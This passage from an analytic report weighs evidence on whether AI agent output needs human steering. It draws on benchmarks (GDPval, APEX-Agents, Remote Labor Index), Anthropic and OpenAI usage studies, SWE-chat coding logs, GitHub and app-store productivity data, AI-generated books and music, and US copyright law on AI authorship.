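Two other tests use office work, and agents score higher on them. GDPval, from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quotation for a medical-equipment customer. The tasks take professionals seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's output with a professional's and say which they prefer. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60 per cent of these comparisons and tied 14 per cent. The 74 per cent total isn't an automation rate in the index's sense, because a client might accept work that lost the comparison. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The agent works in a file system cluttered with documents about unrelated clients, and an AI grades its answers against a list of facts. Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, 30 per cent.

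Brand and Burnham, who reviewed all three tests for the research group Epoch AI, think even top scores would not show that AI could take over whole occupations. Each task comes as a single complete prompt, but in ordinary work people find out what a client wants by asking, showing drafts and being told they have misunderstood. They also have to know the company's policies and which of its hundreds of files matter. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers with coding agents already do.

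This criticism is strong for office jobs. It also has some force for the Remote Labor Index, because the freelancers who had finished the projects supplied the briefs, and the researchers asked them for anything missing. A brief assembled after the job may include answers the client gave during the work. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or a team, and covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

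But plenty of real work does arrive as a brief and some files, as on freelance marketplaces, and Brand and Burnham accept that the set-up is more natural there. The single prompt can also make the test harder for the agent. A freelancer who was unsure about the bathroom could usually ask, and could revise the drawings after seeing the client's reaction, while the agent had only one attempt.

Testing agents on the untidy work of a real office can show how much a clear brief matters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capability.

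*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap between METR-style horizons and figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates are extrapolations from Epoch AI's index, not METR measurements, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The ratios are therefore rough, but only an enormous error would close the gap.

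### Unaided agents and the three versions of the claim

The middle version, that AI output has value only when a person steers or repairs it, does not hold as a general rule. Fable 5 turned about 38 briefs into work that evaluators thought a client would have accepted from a professional, and nobody corrected it along the way. The strong version also fails for these projects, unless writing the brief counts as substantial labour, and the index has no data on how long that took. Both conclusions rest on evaluators' judgments of what a client would accept, and no client bought the files.

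The middle version may well be right for the other 200 or so projects, but we can't tell from the index, which is only the first round of the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose. A rejected ring design might have needed one comment about the prongs or a complete remake, and nobody ran the later rounds to find out. A failure rate of 84 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 84 per cent of the work needs a person throughout.

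Researchers picked the tasks and set the standard in these tests, so the results are not evidence against the weak version. METR has begun to test whether models can set standards themselves, and they do badly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The article's explanation is that developers train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and such training is much harder where success is vague or slow to show.

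METR (2026) found the same weakness in Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A model that could design a useful evaluation would still be acting on METR's request, but people would have much less to specify.

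## Usage records: who makes the decisions when people use AI agents

Tests of unaided agents deliberately exclude human help. Usage records come from ordinary work, in which people can steer an agent as much or as little as they like, so they give the most direct evidence of how much steering people do. They are weaker evidence of how much steering the work needs, because people may supervise closely only out of habit.

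### How companies study transcripts that their researchers don't read

Companies that sell agents hold transcripts of what each user typed and what the agent did. To protect privacy, their researchers have an AI model read the transcripts and answer the same questions about each one, such as what kind of work it was, who made the decisions and whether the user got what they wanted. The researchers see only the totals.

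Some of the model's answers are easy to check. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), more than 90 per cent of the sessions that the model labelled as writing or changing code also showed changed lines in automatic logs. It is harder to check who made a decision, because a session may be too long and complicated for people to label reliably. The records also don't cover what happens after a session ends.

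Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell AI agents, benefit if customers believe that agents do a great deal, and also if the public believes that people remain in charge. Outsiders cannot recheck the transcripts, though Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies using its aggregate data.

### Planning and execution in Claude Code

Anthropic's study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people who used its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

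Suppose the furniture maker's sales director asks Claude Code for a web page on which customers can design their own bench. The director decides that customers can choose the length and the wood but not the shape, and that the page must show a price. Claude decides which files to create and how to store the prices. If the session has 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, and the director makes the average share of each, the director makes 7 of the planning decisions and 8 of the execution decisions, or 30 per cent of the total. A count of decisions gives the same weight to choosing what to sell and naming a file, so this figure does not reflect that the director made most of the decisions that determine whether the page is useful.

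The middle version of the claim is about steering and repair, so it matters when the user makes a planning decision. A user who rules out custom shapes in the first request is specifying the work, while one who does so after seeing a page full of them is steering it. Anthropic's measure counts both as planning by the user. A typical session has about four requests, so people usually stay involved after the first, but a later request may be a correction, an addition or a new job.

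Claude made the other 30 per cent of the planning decisions, which can include what counts as done. Users therefore already hand over some of the decisions that the weak version reserves for people.

On average, Claude took about ten actions per request, such as reading a file or running a command, and produced about 2,400 words of output. It took about eight actions per request when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

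The study excluded non-interactive use, such as runs that other software starts. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. People probably steer this work least, so the averages describe the agent's more closely supervised work.

### Does expertise make sessions succeed?

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert, and a senior engineer asking their first question about a programming language would count as a beginner.

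Users with more expertise succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77 per cent of sessions, and the other users in 91 to 92 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for the other users.

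These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of user, which rules out some simple explanations. But the measures of expertise and verified success overlap. Expertise depends partly on what the user asks Claude to verify, and verified success depends partly on passing tests, so a user who asks Claude to run the tests can score higher on both even if the code is no better. Expertise also depends on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so a session that goes badly for some other reason might make a competent user look like a novice.

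In the raw figures, experts' requests set off 12 actions and novices' requests five, a gap of 140 per cent. Most of that gap seems to come from what experts work on and which model they use. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the occupation, the month and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point scale went with 9 per cent more actions, which compounds to about 41 per cent more over four steps.

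Expertise probably causes some of the success associated with it, since someone who knows what correct accounts look like can ask for them and notice errors. A better test would give novices and experts the same tasks and have people who had not seen the transcripts grade the results.

Intermediate users did nearly as well as experts, so if expertise does cause success, a little of it gives most of the gain. Knowing how to program seems to matter less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, and everybody else 29 per cent. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic suggests this may be because managers are more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied.

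### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

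By default, users must approve each action that Claude Code takes, but they can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it for all actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions.

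Both changes make sense if people move from approving steps to watching the work. People who approve every command can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they let the agent run, they have to stop it when it goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users might also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). It also stopped to gather test results, clarify vague requests or ask for passwords and permissions. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most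 complex tasks as on the simplest.

The February study also covered Anthropic's application programming interface (API), through which businesses build Claude into their own software. From a sample of almost a million actions, Anthropic estimated that 73 per cent had a person involved in some way. This is an upper limit, because the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, although someone may have reviewed the result later in a system that Anthropic can't see. The sample counts actions rather than jobs, so an agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times as much as one that drafts a single email.

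People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex, so supervision did not increase with difficulty. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom.

### Chat and business software

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into augmentation and automation. The table shows the shares for the Claude chat app from the January report (Anthropic, 2026). Automation includes directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.

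| Month of sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, according to the March report by Anthropic (2026). The chat figures therefore show no steady trend toward automation, despite the release of several new models.

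Anthropic's automation share also includes what it calls feedback loops. Its June 2026 index report gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Because that user is steering, the directive share, which excludes feedback loops, is a better estimate of how often people hand over a whole task. In November 2025, it was about a third of chat conversations.

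Businesses that use Claude through the API automate much more. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77 per cent of business uses were automated, and automation still dominated in November. Companies had Claude process documents, manage email and answer customers' questions about bills. The automated share of API traffic then fell sharply in February 2026. By then Claude Code had grown to a large share of that traffic, and its users often go back and forth with the agent. The drop may therefore reflect a change in the mix of customers, with businesses automating as much as before.

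In the chat app, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to hand over whole tasks and more likely to work through several versions with Claude. Anthropic had expected the opposite, that experienced users would automate more. Their conversations' success rate was about 5 percentage points higher, or 3 to 4 points after Anthropic adjusted for the task and other differences. Experienced users may have learned that iterating works better, but people who got poor results may also have left, leaving long-term users whose tasks suit Claude.

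### The same job in two products

The June index report compares how people make the same thing in different products. Half of the conversations that produced a blog post or article in the chat app or Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, took 13 or more exchanges. The requests in Claude Code were similar, but the median session that produced a blog post or article contained only one human request.

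Across all sessions, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of AI autonomy. This could be because Claude Code users more often choose Anthropic's most capable models, but the gap was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. The product therefore seems to matter more than the model.

This is evidence that the AI didn't need 13 rounds of correction to write a blog post. It isn't conclusive, because people who write posts in a coding agent may have stored a style guide and earlier posts for the agent to read. They would then have specified what they wanted beforehand, as the writer at Techdirt did with an AI editor. Users of the chat app may also care more about the wording or enjoy revising. The records don't show whether the posts written from a single request were good enough to publish or whether the users rewrote them afterwards.

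*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the AI company Perplexity to compare its Search product, which answers questions, with its agent, Computer. It compares sessions that began with nearly identical requests. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. Computer users expressed dissatisfaction 55 per cent less often per request, and more of their follow-up requests were about checking or extending the result.

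On matched tasks, Yang and colleagues estimate that a person would take 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with Computer. The comparison has a weakness, because people who type the same words may want different things. Someone who opens Search may want only an answer, while someone who opens Computer probably wants finished work. Still, the change in follow-up requests suggests that more autonomous AI shifts people's effort from directing the work to checking it.

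### OpenAI's staff and everybody else

OpenAI released Codex, its coding and office agent, in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared its use with ChatGPT's among individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's own staff. All the researchers were OpenAI employees or contractors. They measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The figures are for June 2026.

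| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens | Codex users who never ran two agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% | 63.9% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% | 10.7% |

The first two columns cover 28 days and the last covers one week. In that week, 28.6 per cent of OpenAI's staff had five or more agents working at the same time. The median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June. For the top 1 per cent, the total was about 71 hours a day, or roughly three agents running around the clock. Nobody can closely steer that much work, though people may still check the results.

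OpenAI's staff are unusual users because they have no usage limits, they know the models well, and the company ran training sessions to get everyone using Codex. They may also have had access to models that customers could not buy. But the company's legal and recruiting staff went from hardly using Codex in January 2026 to producing most of their output with it a few months later, so the change was not limited to programmers.

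Customers are also sending agents larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent by May 2026. The sample covered 0.1 per cent of individual accounts, from people who let OpenAI train on their data.

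Part of the rise could come from people using Codex more. If one request in 100 is an eight-hour job, a person who sends ten requests a month has about a 10 per cent chance of sending at least one, and a person who sends 30 has about a 26 per cent chance, even though the jobs are no bigger. The measure also records what people asked for, whether or not Codex managed it. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, which fits a pattern in which people hand over a big job and then ask for smaller changes.

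People can also direct agents without steering each job by writing reusable instructions, which OpenAI calls skills. Codex users can store a procedure, such as a company's format for sales reports, and have agents follow it whenever it applies. Some skills come with Codex. The share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4 per cent in early March to 26.6 per cent in mid-June.

### How often people correct coding agents

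Records that don't come from the companies selling agents show much more correction by users. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had agreed to publish their logs. About 69 per cent of the sessions used Claude Code. The dataset runs to September 2026, so it is newer than the company studies, and it links each session to the code the developer finally saved to the project.

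In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2 per cent of requests, for example by correcting it, rejecting what it had done or reporting that something was broken. In 41 per cent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the saved code, a practice often called vibe coding. These sessions rose from under 20 per cent of the total in February to over half in recent months. Users objected about as often in them as in other sessions, so people who write little or no code may still steer the agent a great deal.

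The 50 per cent figure exaggerates how many jobs need correction, because jobs that go badly produce more requests than jobs that go well. If a developer gives an agent ten jobs, nine might succeed after one request each, while the tenth takes 11 requests, ten of them corrections. Half of the 20 requests would then be corrections, though only one job in ten needed any. Real sessions are less lopsided, since most take several requests. Baumann and colleagues also used AI models to label the objections, and they warn against taking those labels at face value.

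The code gives firmer evidence. Only 59.4 per cent of the agents' code ended up in the saved version, and most of the rest was code that people chose not to keep. The figure was 44.3 per cent in the dataset's first release in April, but the later release covers more than three times as many projects and a wider mix of agents, so the agents may not have improved by that much. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions of agent-written code by hand, and in 92 of them the deleted code did not reappear in any form.

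An agent can be useful even if users throw away two fifths of its output, since drafts take little effort to produce, but somebody has to decide which parts to keep. In vibe-coding sessions, users kept more of the code (65 per cent), perhaps because it was better or because they looked at it less closely. An automatic security checker found 0.47 new possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 saved lines in those sessions, compared with 0.15 where the person and the agent both wrote code and 0.12 where the person wrote it all. The projects also differ, so the way of working may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a reason to doubt that people kept more because the code was better.

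Vibe coding also used about three times as many tokens per saved line as joint work. An agent that writes, deletes and rewrites code produces more tokens than one that gets it right the first time, so OpenAI's token counts for Codex measure how much people use agents but not how much useful work the agents do.

SWE-chat is biased toward early adopters who publish their work, and about 16 per cent of its sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. It also misses some of the worst failures, because the log never reaches the public record if a developer abandons everything the agent did.

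The SWE-chat data also conflict with Anthropic's finding about how often Claude stops to ask questions and how often users interrupt it. Claude Code asked the user for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent, depending on how much code they wrote themselves. This may be because the two studies define clarification differently. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification uses a special function for asking questions, so their count may miss questions that Claude asked in an ordinary reply.

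### What agents can do and what people let them do

People may supervise an agent closely because it would otherwise fail or because they have not yet tried leaving it alone. Anthropic argues that the second reason is important. It uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy models could handle and the autonomy users give them.

One of Anthropic's arguments is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas better models would have caused a jump at each release. This is weak evidence, because people switch to new models at different times and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, both of which could hide a jump. Anthropic also found that, between August and December 2025, its own staff's success rate on their hardest Claude Code tasks doubled while the number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that people could supervise less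 without getting worse results, but Anthropic also released better models during those months, so greater trust may not be the main cause.

Anthropic also compares its longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, so the comparison doesn't show that users were holding the agent back, at least in the longest turns.

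Comparisons between products and between groups of users are better evidence. The same Claude model works with more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat, and OpenAI's staff delegate far more to Codex than its customers do. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only ability mattered, people would use the same model in similar ways everywhere. They attribute the differences to factors such as access to files, training, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing the work.

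The agents' ability also matters. *SWE-Together* (2026) presents a test that turns real coding sessions into repeatable tasks, in which a simulated user responds to the agent's work and corrects it. Since every agent faces the same kind of user, differences in the number of corrections come from the agents rather than from people's habits or trust. Agents that solved more of the tasks needed clearly fewer corrections. The simulated user cannot interrupt an agent mid-turn. The test also works best when the goals are clear, so it leaves out much of the vague, open-ended work that would probably need the most human steering.

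## From more output to products that people use

An agent can complete a coding session successfully and still produce software that nobody runs. Programming is a good field for studying this gap because developers leave a dated record of each stage of their work, and app stores count the apps that reach the public.

### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most open software projects keep their code. Demirer also helped develop the chaining model. The team combined GitHub's public records with confidential Microsoft data on who used GitHub Copilot.

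The records cover several stages of software development. A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a request for others to review the changes and merge them into the project. Occasionally, someone packages the project as a release, a numbered version that users can install.

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A supervised agent, such as Claude Code running on the developer's own computer, edits code while the developer watches. An autonomous agent takes a task, works on it alone on a remote computer and returns a pull request.

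Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been about equally active on the same date a year earlier, then compared their later activity. They went back a year because many people in a current comparison group would have been using AI privately. The table shows how much more the adopters produced 21 to 30 weeks after they started, when the initial burst of experimenting was over.

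| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | about +30% |

Commits rose by about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent when supervised agents were added, and 180 per cent when autonomous agents were added too. Releases rose by only about 30 per cent, but that figure excludes autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases. Even without autonomous agents, the gain in commits is almost five times the gain in releases.

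The 180 per cent is an average of each developer's percentage gain, so it exaggerates the growth in total output. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but together they produce only 11 per cent more. In the study, supervised agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active. Commits measure activity, not time saved, so these gains are compatible with the slowdown in METR's first developer trial.

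Some of the gain may come from people adopting a new tool just as they get busy. To test for this, the team ran the same comparison on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits were 23 per cent higher in the long run, compared with 109 per cent for supervised agents.

The release figures are the weakest in the table. They cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, so they exclude anyone whom AI helped to publish for the first time. Nearly all the measured gain from supervised agents came from users of Claude Code, for whom the estimate was 29 per cent, while the estimates for Copilot's agent and Codex were close to zero. Each release also counts once, however much it contains, so the count would not change if a project with monthly releases started putting twice as much into each one.

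All the developers had adopted their tools by December 2025, so the study provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

### What holds the code up

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop from commits to releases to weak links. They fitted the CES formula to the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing code. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next. The 26 per cent ceiling calculated earlier uses this value. At this elasticity, a team that doubles its code without doing more reviewing gains little.

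In the fitted model, the output of the previous stage has a weight of three quarters at each stage and human work has a weight of one quarter. With those values, autocomplete's more than threefold increase in code should raise releases by about 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent in the table. Unlimited code would raise them by only 9.5 per cent, so by 2022 these developers had already gained almost all they could from writing code faster. Supervised agents raised releases by 20 per cent, more than unlimited code could in the model, so they must also have helped at later stages. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of those stages.

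This evidence is only suggestive, as they acknowledge. They chose two values to fit five numbers and assumed that both values were the same at every stage. They also never observed anyone reviewing code. Above all, they assumed that AI output is worthless until a person has reviewed it, unless the AI is so good that it needs no review. The estimate therefore can't support the strong version of the claim, that AI output has no practical value without substantial human labour.

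Not all the delays come from having to direct the AI. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, product decisions, design reviews, testing and compliance held up new features, and faster coding just adds work to the queue. Product decisions are a form of specification, which an AI might one day need less of. Stanford Law School's *When Claude Code Meets Apple’s App Store* (2026) describes a different kind of delay. Apple requires accurate privacy disclosures and has human reviewers check an app's design. An app from a perfect agent would have to go through the same review as one written by a person.

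### More apps, the same amount of use

Demirer and colleagues then counted new apps in four marketplaces and measured how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months. Apple doesn't publish downloads, so they counted ratings for its store.

| Marketplace | New apps per month | New apps with almost no audience |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 from 2023 to early 2025; about 100,000 in April 2026 | From 79% to 86% (under 10 ratings) |
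| Google Play | 42,000 in January 2025; about 60,000 in mid-2026 | Small rise (100 downloads or fewer) |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023; about 13,000 in mid-2026 | From 18% to 31% (under 10 downloads) |

The fourth marketplace, SourceForge, which offers older kinds of desktop software, showed no acceleration. Total use of new apps did not rise anywhere. It was roughly stable in Apple's and Google's stores and kept falling in Chrome's.

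Demirer and colleagues suggest two possible explanations but cannot distinguish between them. The extra apps may be poor, because AI makes it easy to write an app but not to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want. Or they may be as good as earlier ones but people have not found them, because top search places and users' time are limited. People also need time to discover new apps, and the data cover little more than a year of coding agents.

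They also conclude that the new apps did not give people a better choice, because a growing share found no audience. That doesn't follow from the share alone. Suppose the number of new apps in Apple's App Store doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent. The number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 10,500 to 14,000. If total use stayed the same, people would be spreading it over a third more apps, and some may have found one that suits them better.

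The largest gap in this evidence is software that never enters a store. Demirer and colleagues name programs that companies write for their own use as an important omission. These figures would not include the field-services startup's AI modules for dispatching and bookkeeping, or the furniture maker's page for designing a bench. AI may be most useful for such programs, because they can be worth writing even if only one firm with an unusual need uses them.

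### Books, pictures and songs

Output has surged in creative markets too, and there are more signs there that people want some of it. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that new e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran AI-detection software on over 50,000 titles and found that the share with AI text was close to zero until 2022 and passed 60 per cent during 2025.

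Books with AI text attracted about 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Most of that gap exists because newcomers and less successful authors use AI more. In a separate sample that followed authors over time, AI books from 2023 had 89 per cent fewer ratings than other books, but only 35 per cent fewer than other books by the same author. Both gaps have since narrowed.

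Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the benefit to readers beyond the price they pay, by 0.4 per cent in 2023 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. The extra titles improved the ranks below the 200 most-used new books in each category and month, but not the top 200. The estimate depends heavily on the method. In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel thought AI could eventually raise the surplus by a quarter to a half, but in a later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they call the gain modest.

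AI books compete for sales in genre fiction. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the full text of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon for AI writing and matched the books to daily sales. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 per cent of the titles and 11.3 per cent of the revenue in the months around their launch. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026. The most successful sold 80,431 copies for $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

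Some of this came at the expense of other writers. In seven of eight genres, novels with no AI text earned less per book if they were launched in 2025 than if they were launched in 2023. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before AI now publish more, so the damage is to earnings and not to the number of books. The comparison over time is not an experiment, and other changes in the market could have contributed.

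Every figure about AI books depends on the detector used to identify them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. Reimers and Waldfogel found almost no AI text in books from before ChatGPT, which suggests that their detector seldom mistakes human writing for AI text. But it could still miss AI text that a person has thoroughly rewritten. The most carefully edited AI books would then be counted as human, and AI books would look worse than they are.

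Buyers chose AI images even when they were labelled as AI. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that companies buy for websites and advertisements. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that artists could sell labelled AI images, except in certain parts of the market, according to the abstract in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). By comparing the parts with and without AI, Goldberg and Lam found that AI increased the quality and variety of the images on sale and displaced images made without it. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the total number of images rose sharply, the number of human-made ones fell dramatically, and buyers favoured the AI images.

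AI displaces some artists more than others. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied a platform for anime- and manga-style art after the launch of a popular image generator. Illustrators who had not taken up AI posted much less, but comic artists posted about as much as before, because a comic needs the same style from one picture to the next.

AI music has the smallest audience relative to its volume. AI tracks passed half of the daily uploads to the French streaming service Deezer in July 2026, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés par IA* (Belfiore, 2026). By October nearly 90,000 arrived every day, but they accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening, Song (2026) reported for the Korean news site Wikitree. Deezer holds that share down. It has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations,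 according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The listening figure therefore shows how much AI music people play when the service does not suggest it.

Many people play AI-generated music without knowing it. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while the company's own data show that 57 per cent of people do (Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Even a small share of AI-made tracks could produce the 57 per cent figure. If one track in 100 were AI-made and people picked tracks without regard to this, 63 per cent of people with 100 tracks in their playlists would have at least one.

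### A novelty or a cheap good?

The unsuccessful apps and songs are not novelties, because they draw no attention at all. Readers were not buying the successful novels for the novelty of a machine-made story either, because none of the books that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied disclosed whether it contained AI text. AI may still be a novelty for some of the people who make things with it. In the GitHub study, commits in the first week with a supervised agent were 259 per cent above normal, more than twice the lasting gain.

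The evidence is consistent with AI making products much easier to produce. People mostly write novels they believe in when each one takes months, but if it takes a day they also publish ones with poor prospects, so the average book gets worse even if every good book still appears. Failure was also common in January 2025, when coding agents were barely in use and 79 per cent of new apps in Apple's store got fewer than ten ratings in three months. A low success rate is therefore poor evidence that AI output is useless, though it does mean that somebody must find the good items.

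Much of that checking has moved from producers to customers and platforms. A novelist who publishes without rereading leaves readers to discover that chapter nine contradicts chapter two. Deezer pays for a detector, and Apple pays reviewers. A producer's savings can therefore overstate what AI saves overall, because records of the producer's work leave out the checking that others do.

Sales also do not show how much a person steered the AI. The novel that earned $643,000 may have had weeks of editing. A better guide is an author known as Coral Hart, who published more than 200 romance novels in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, according to press reports that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite. That averages less than two days and about 250 copies per book. Two days is very little human labour for a novel that 250 people bought, so the strong version of the claim looks wrong for this kind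 of fiction. The middle version, that a person must steer the work or repair the result, could still be right, because a person can correct a lot in two days.

### Why human input can add value in law

In the United States, human work on an AI product can make it more valuable even if it doesn't improve the product, because copyright requires a human author. Without copyright, anyone may copy a picture or a novel and sell it. The leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, began when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image and named an AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026, so the ruling stands. It does not settle how much a person must contribute to count as the author of a work made with AI.

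In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office said that AI output qualifies for copyright only where "a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements" (quoted in Reimers and Waldfogel). A person can meet this test by creatively arranging or changing the output, or by adding their own work that remains visible in it. Writing prompts is not enough. Courts may read the law differently from the Office.

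Only some kinds of human input pass the test. Suppose the furniture maker writes a two-page prompt for a poster of a bench under an olive tree and prints the result unchanged. A competitor could probably use the same picture, however carefully the prompt specified it. If a designer spends an hour repainting the tree and rearranging the scene, the firm can own those changes, though not the parts the AI made. It can defend them in court even if customers would have liked the first picture just as much.

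Being unable to claim copyright matters most to businesses that sell copies. A company that uses AI to write an internal sales report or answer customers' questions loses little without it. Even many book sellers seem to manage without registering their copyright. Reimers and Waldfogel note that US registrations of literary works rose only from about 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024, while the number of new books on Amazon surged.

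Publishers may also want a human author to protect their reputations. Chakrabarty and colleagues recount that in 2026 Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that AI had written much of it.

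## What workers and companies report

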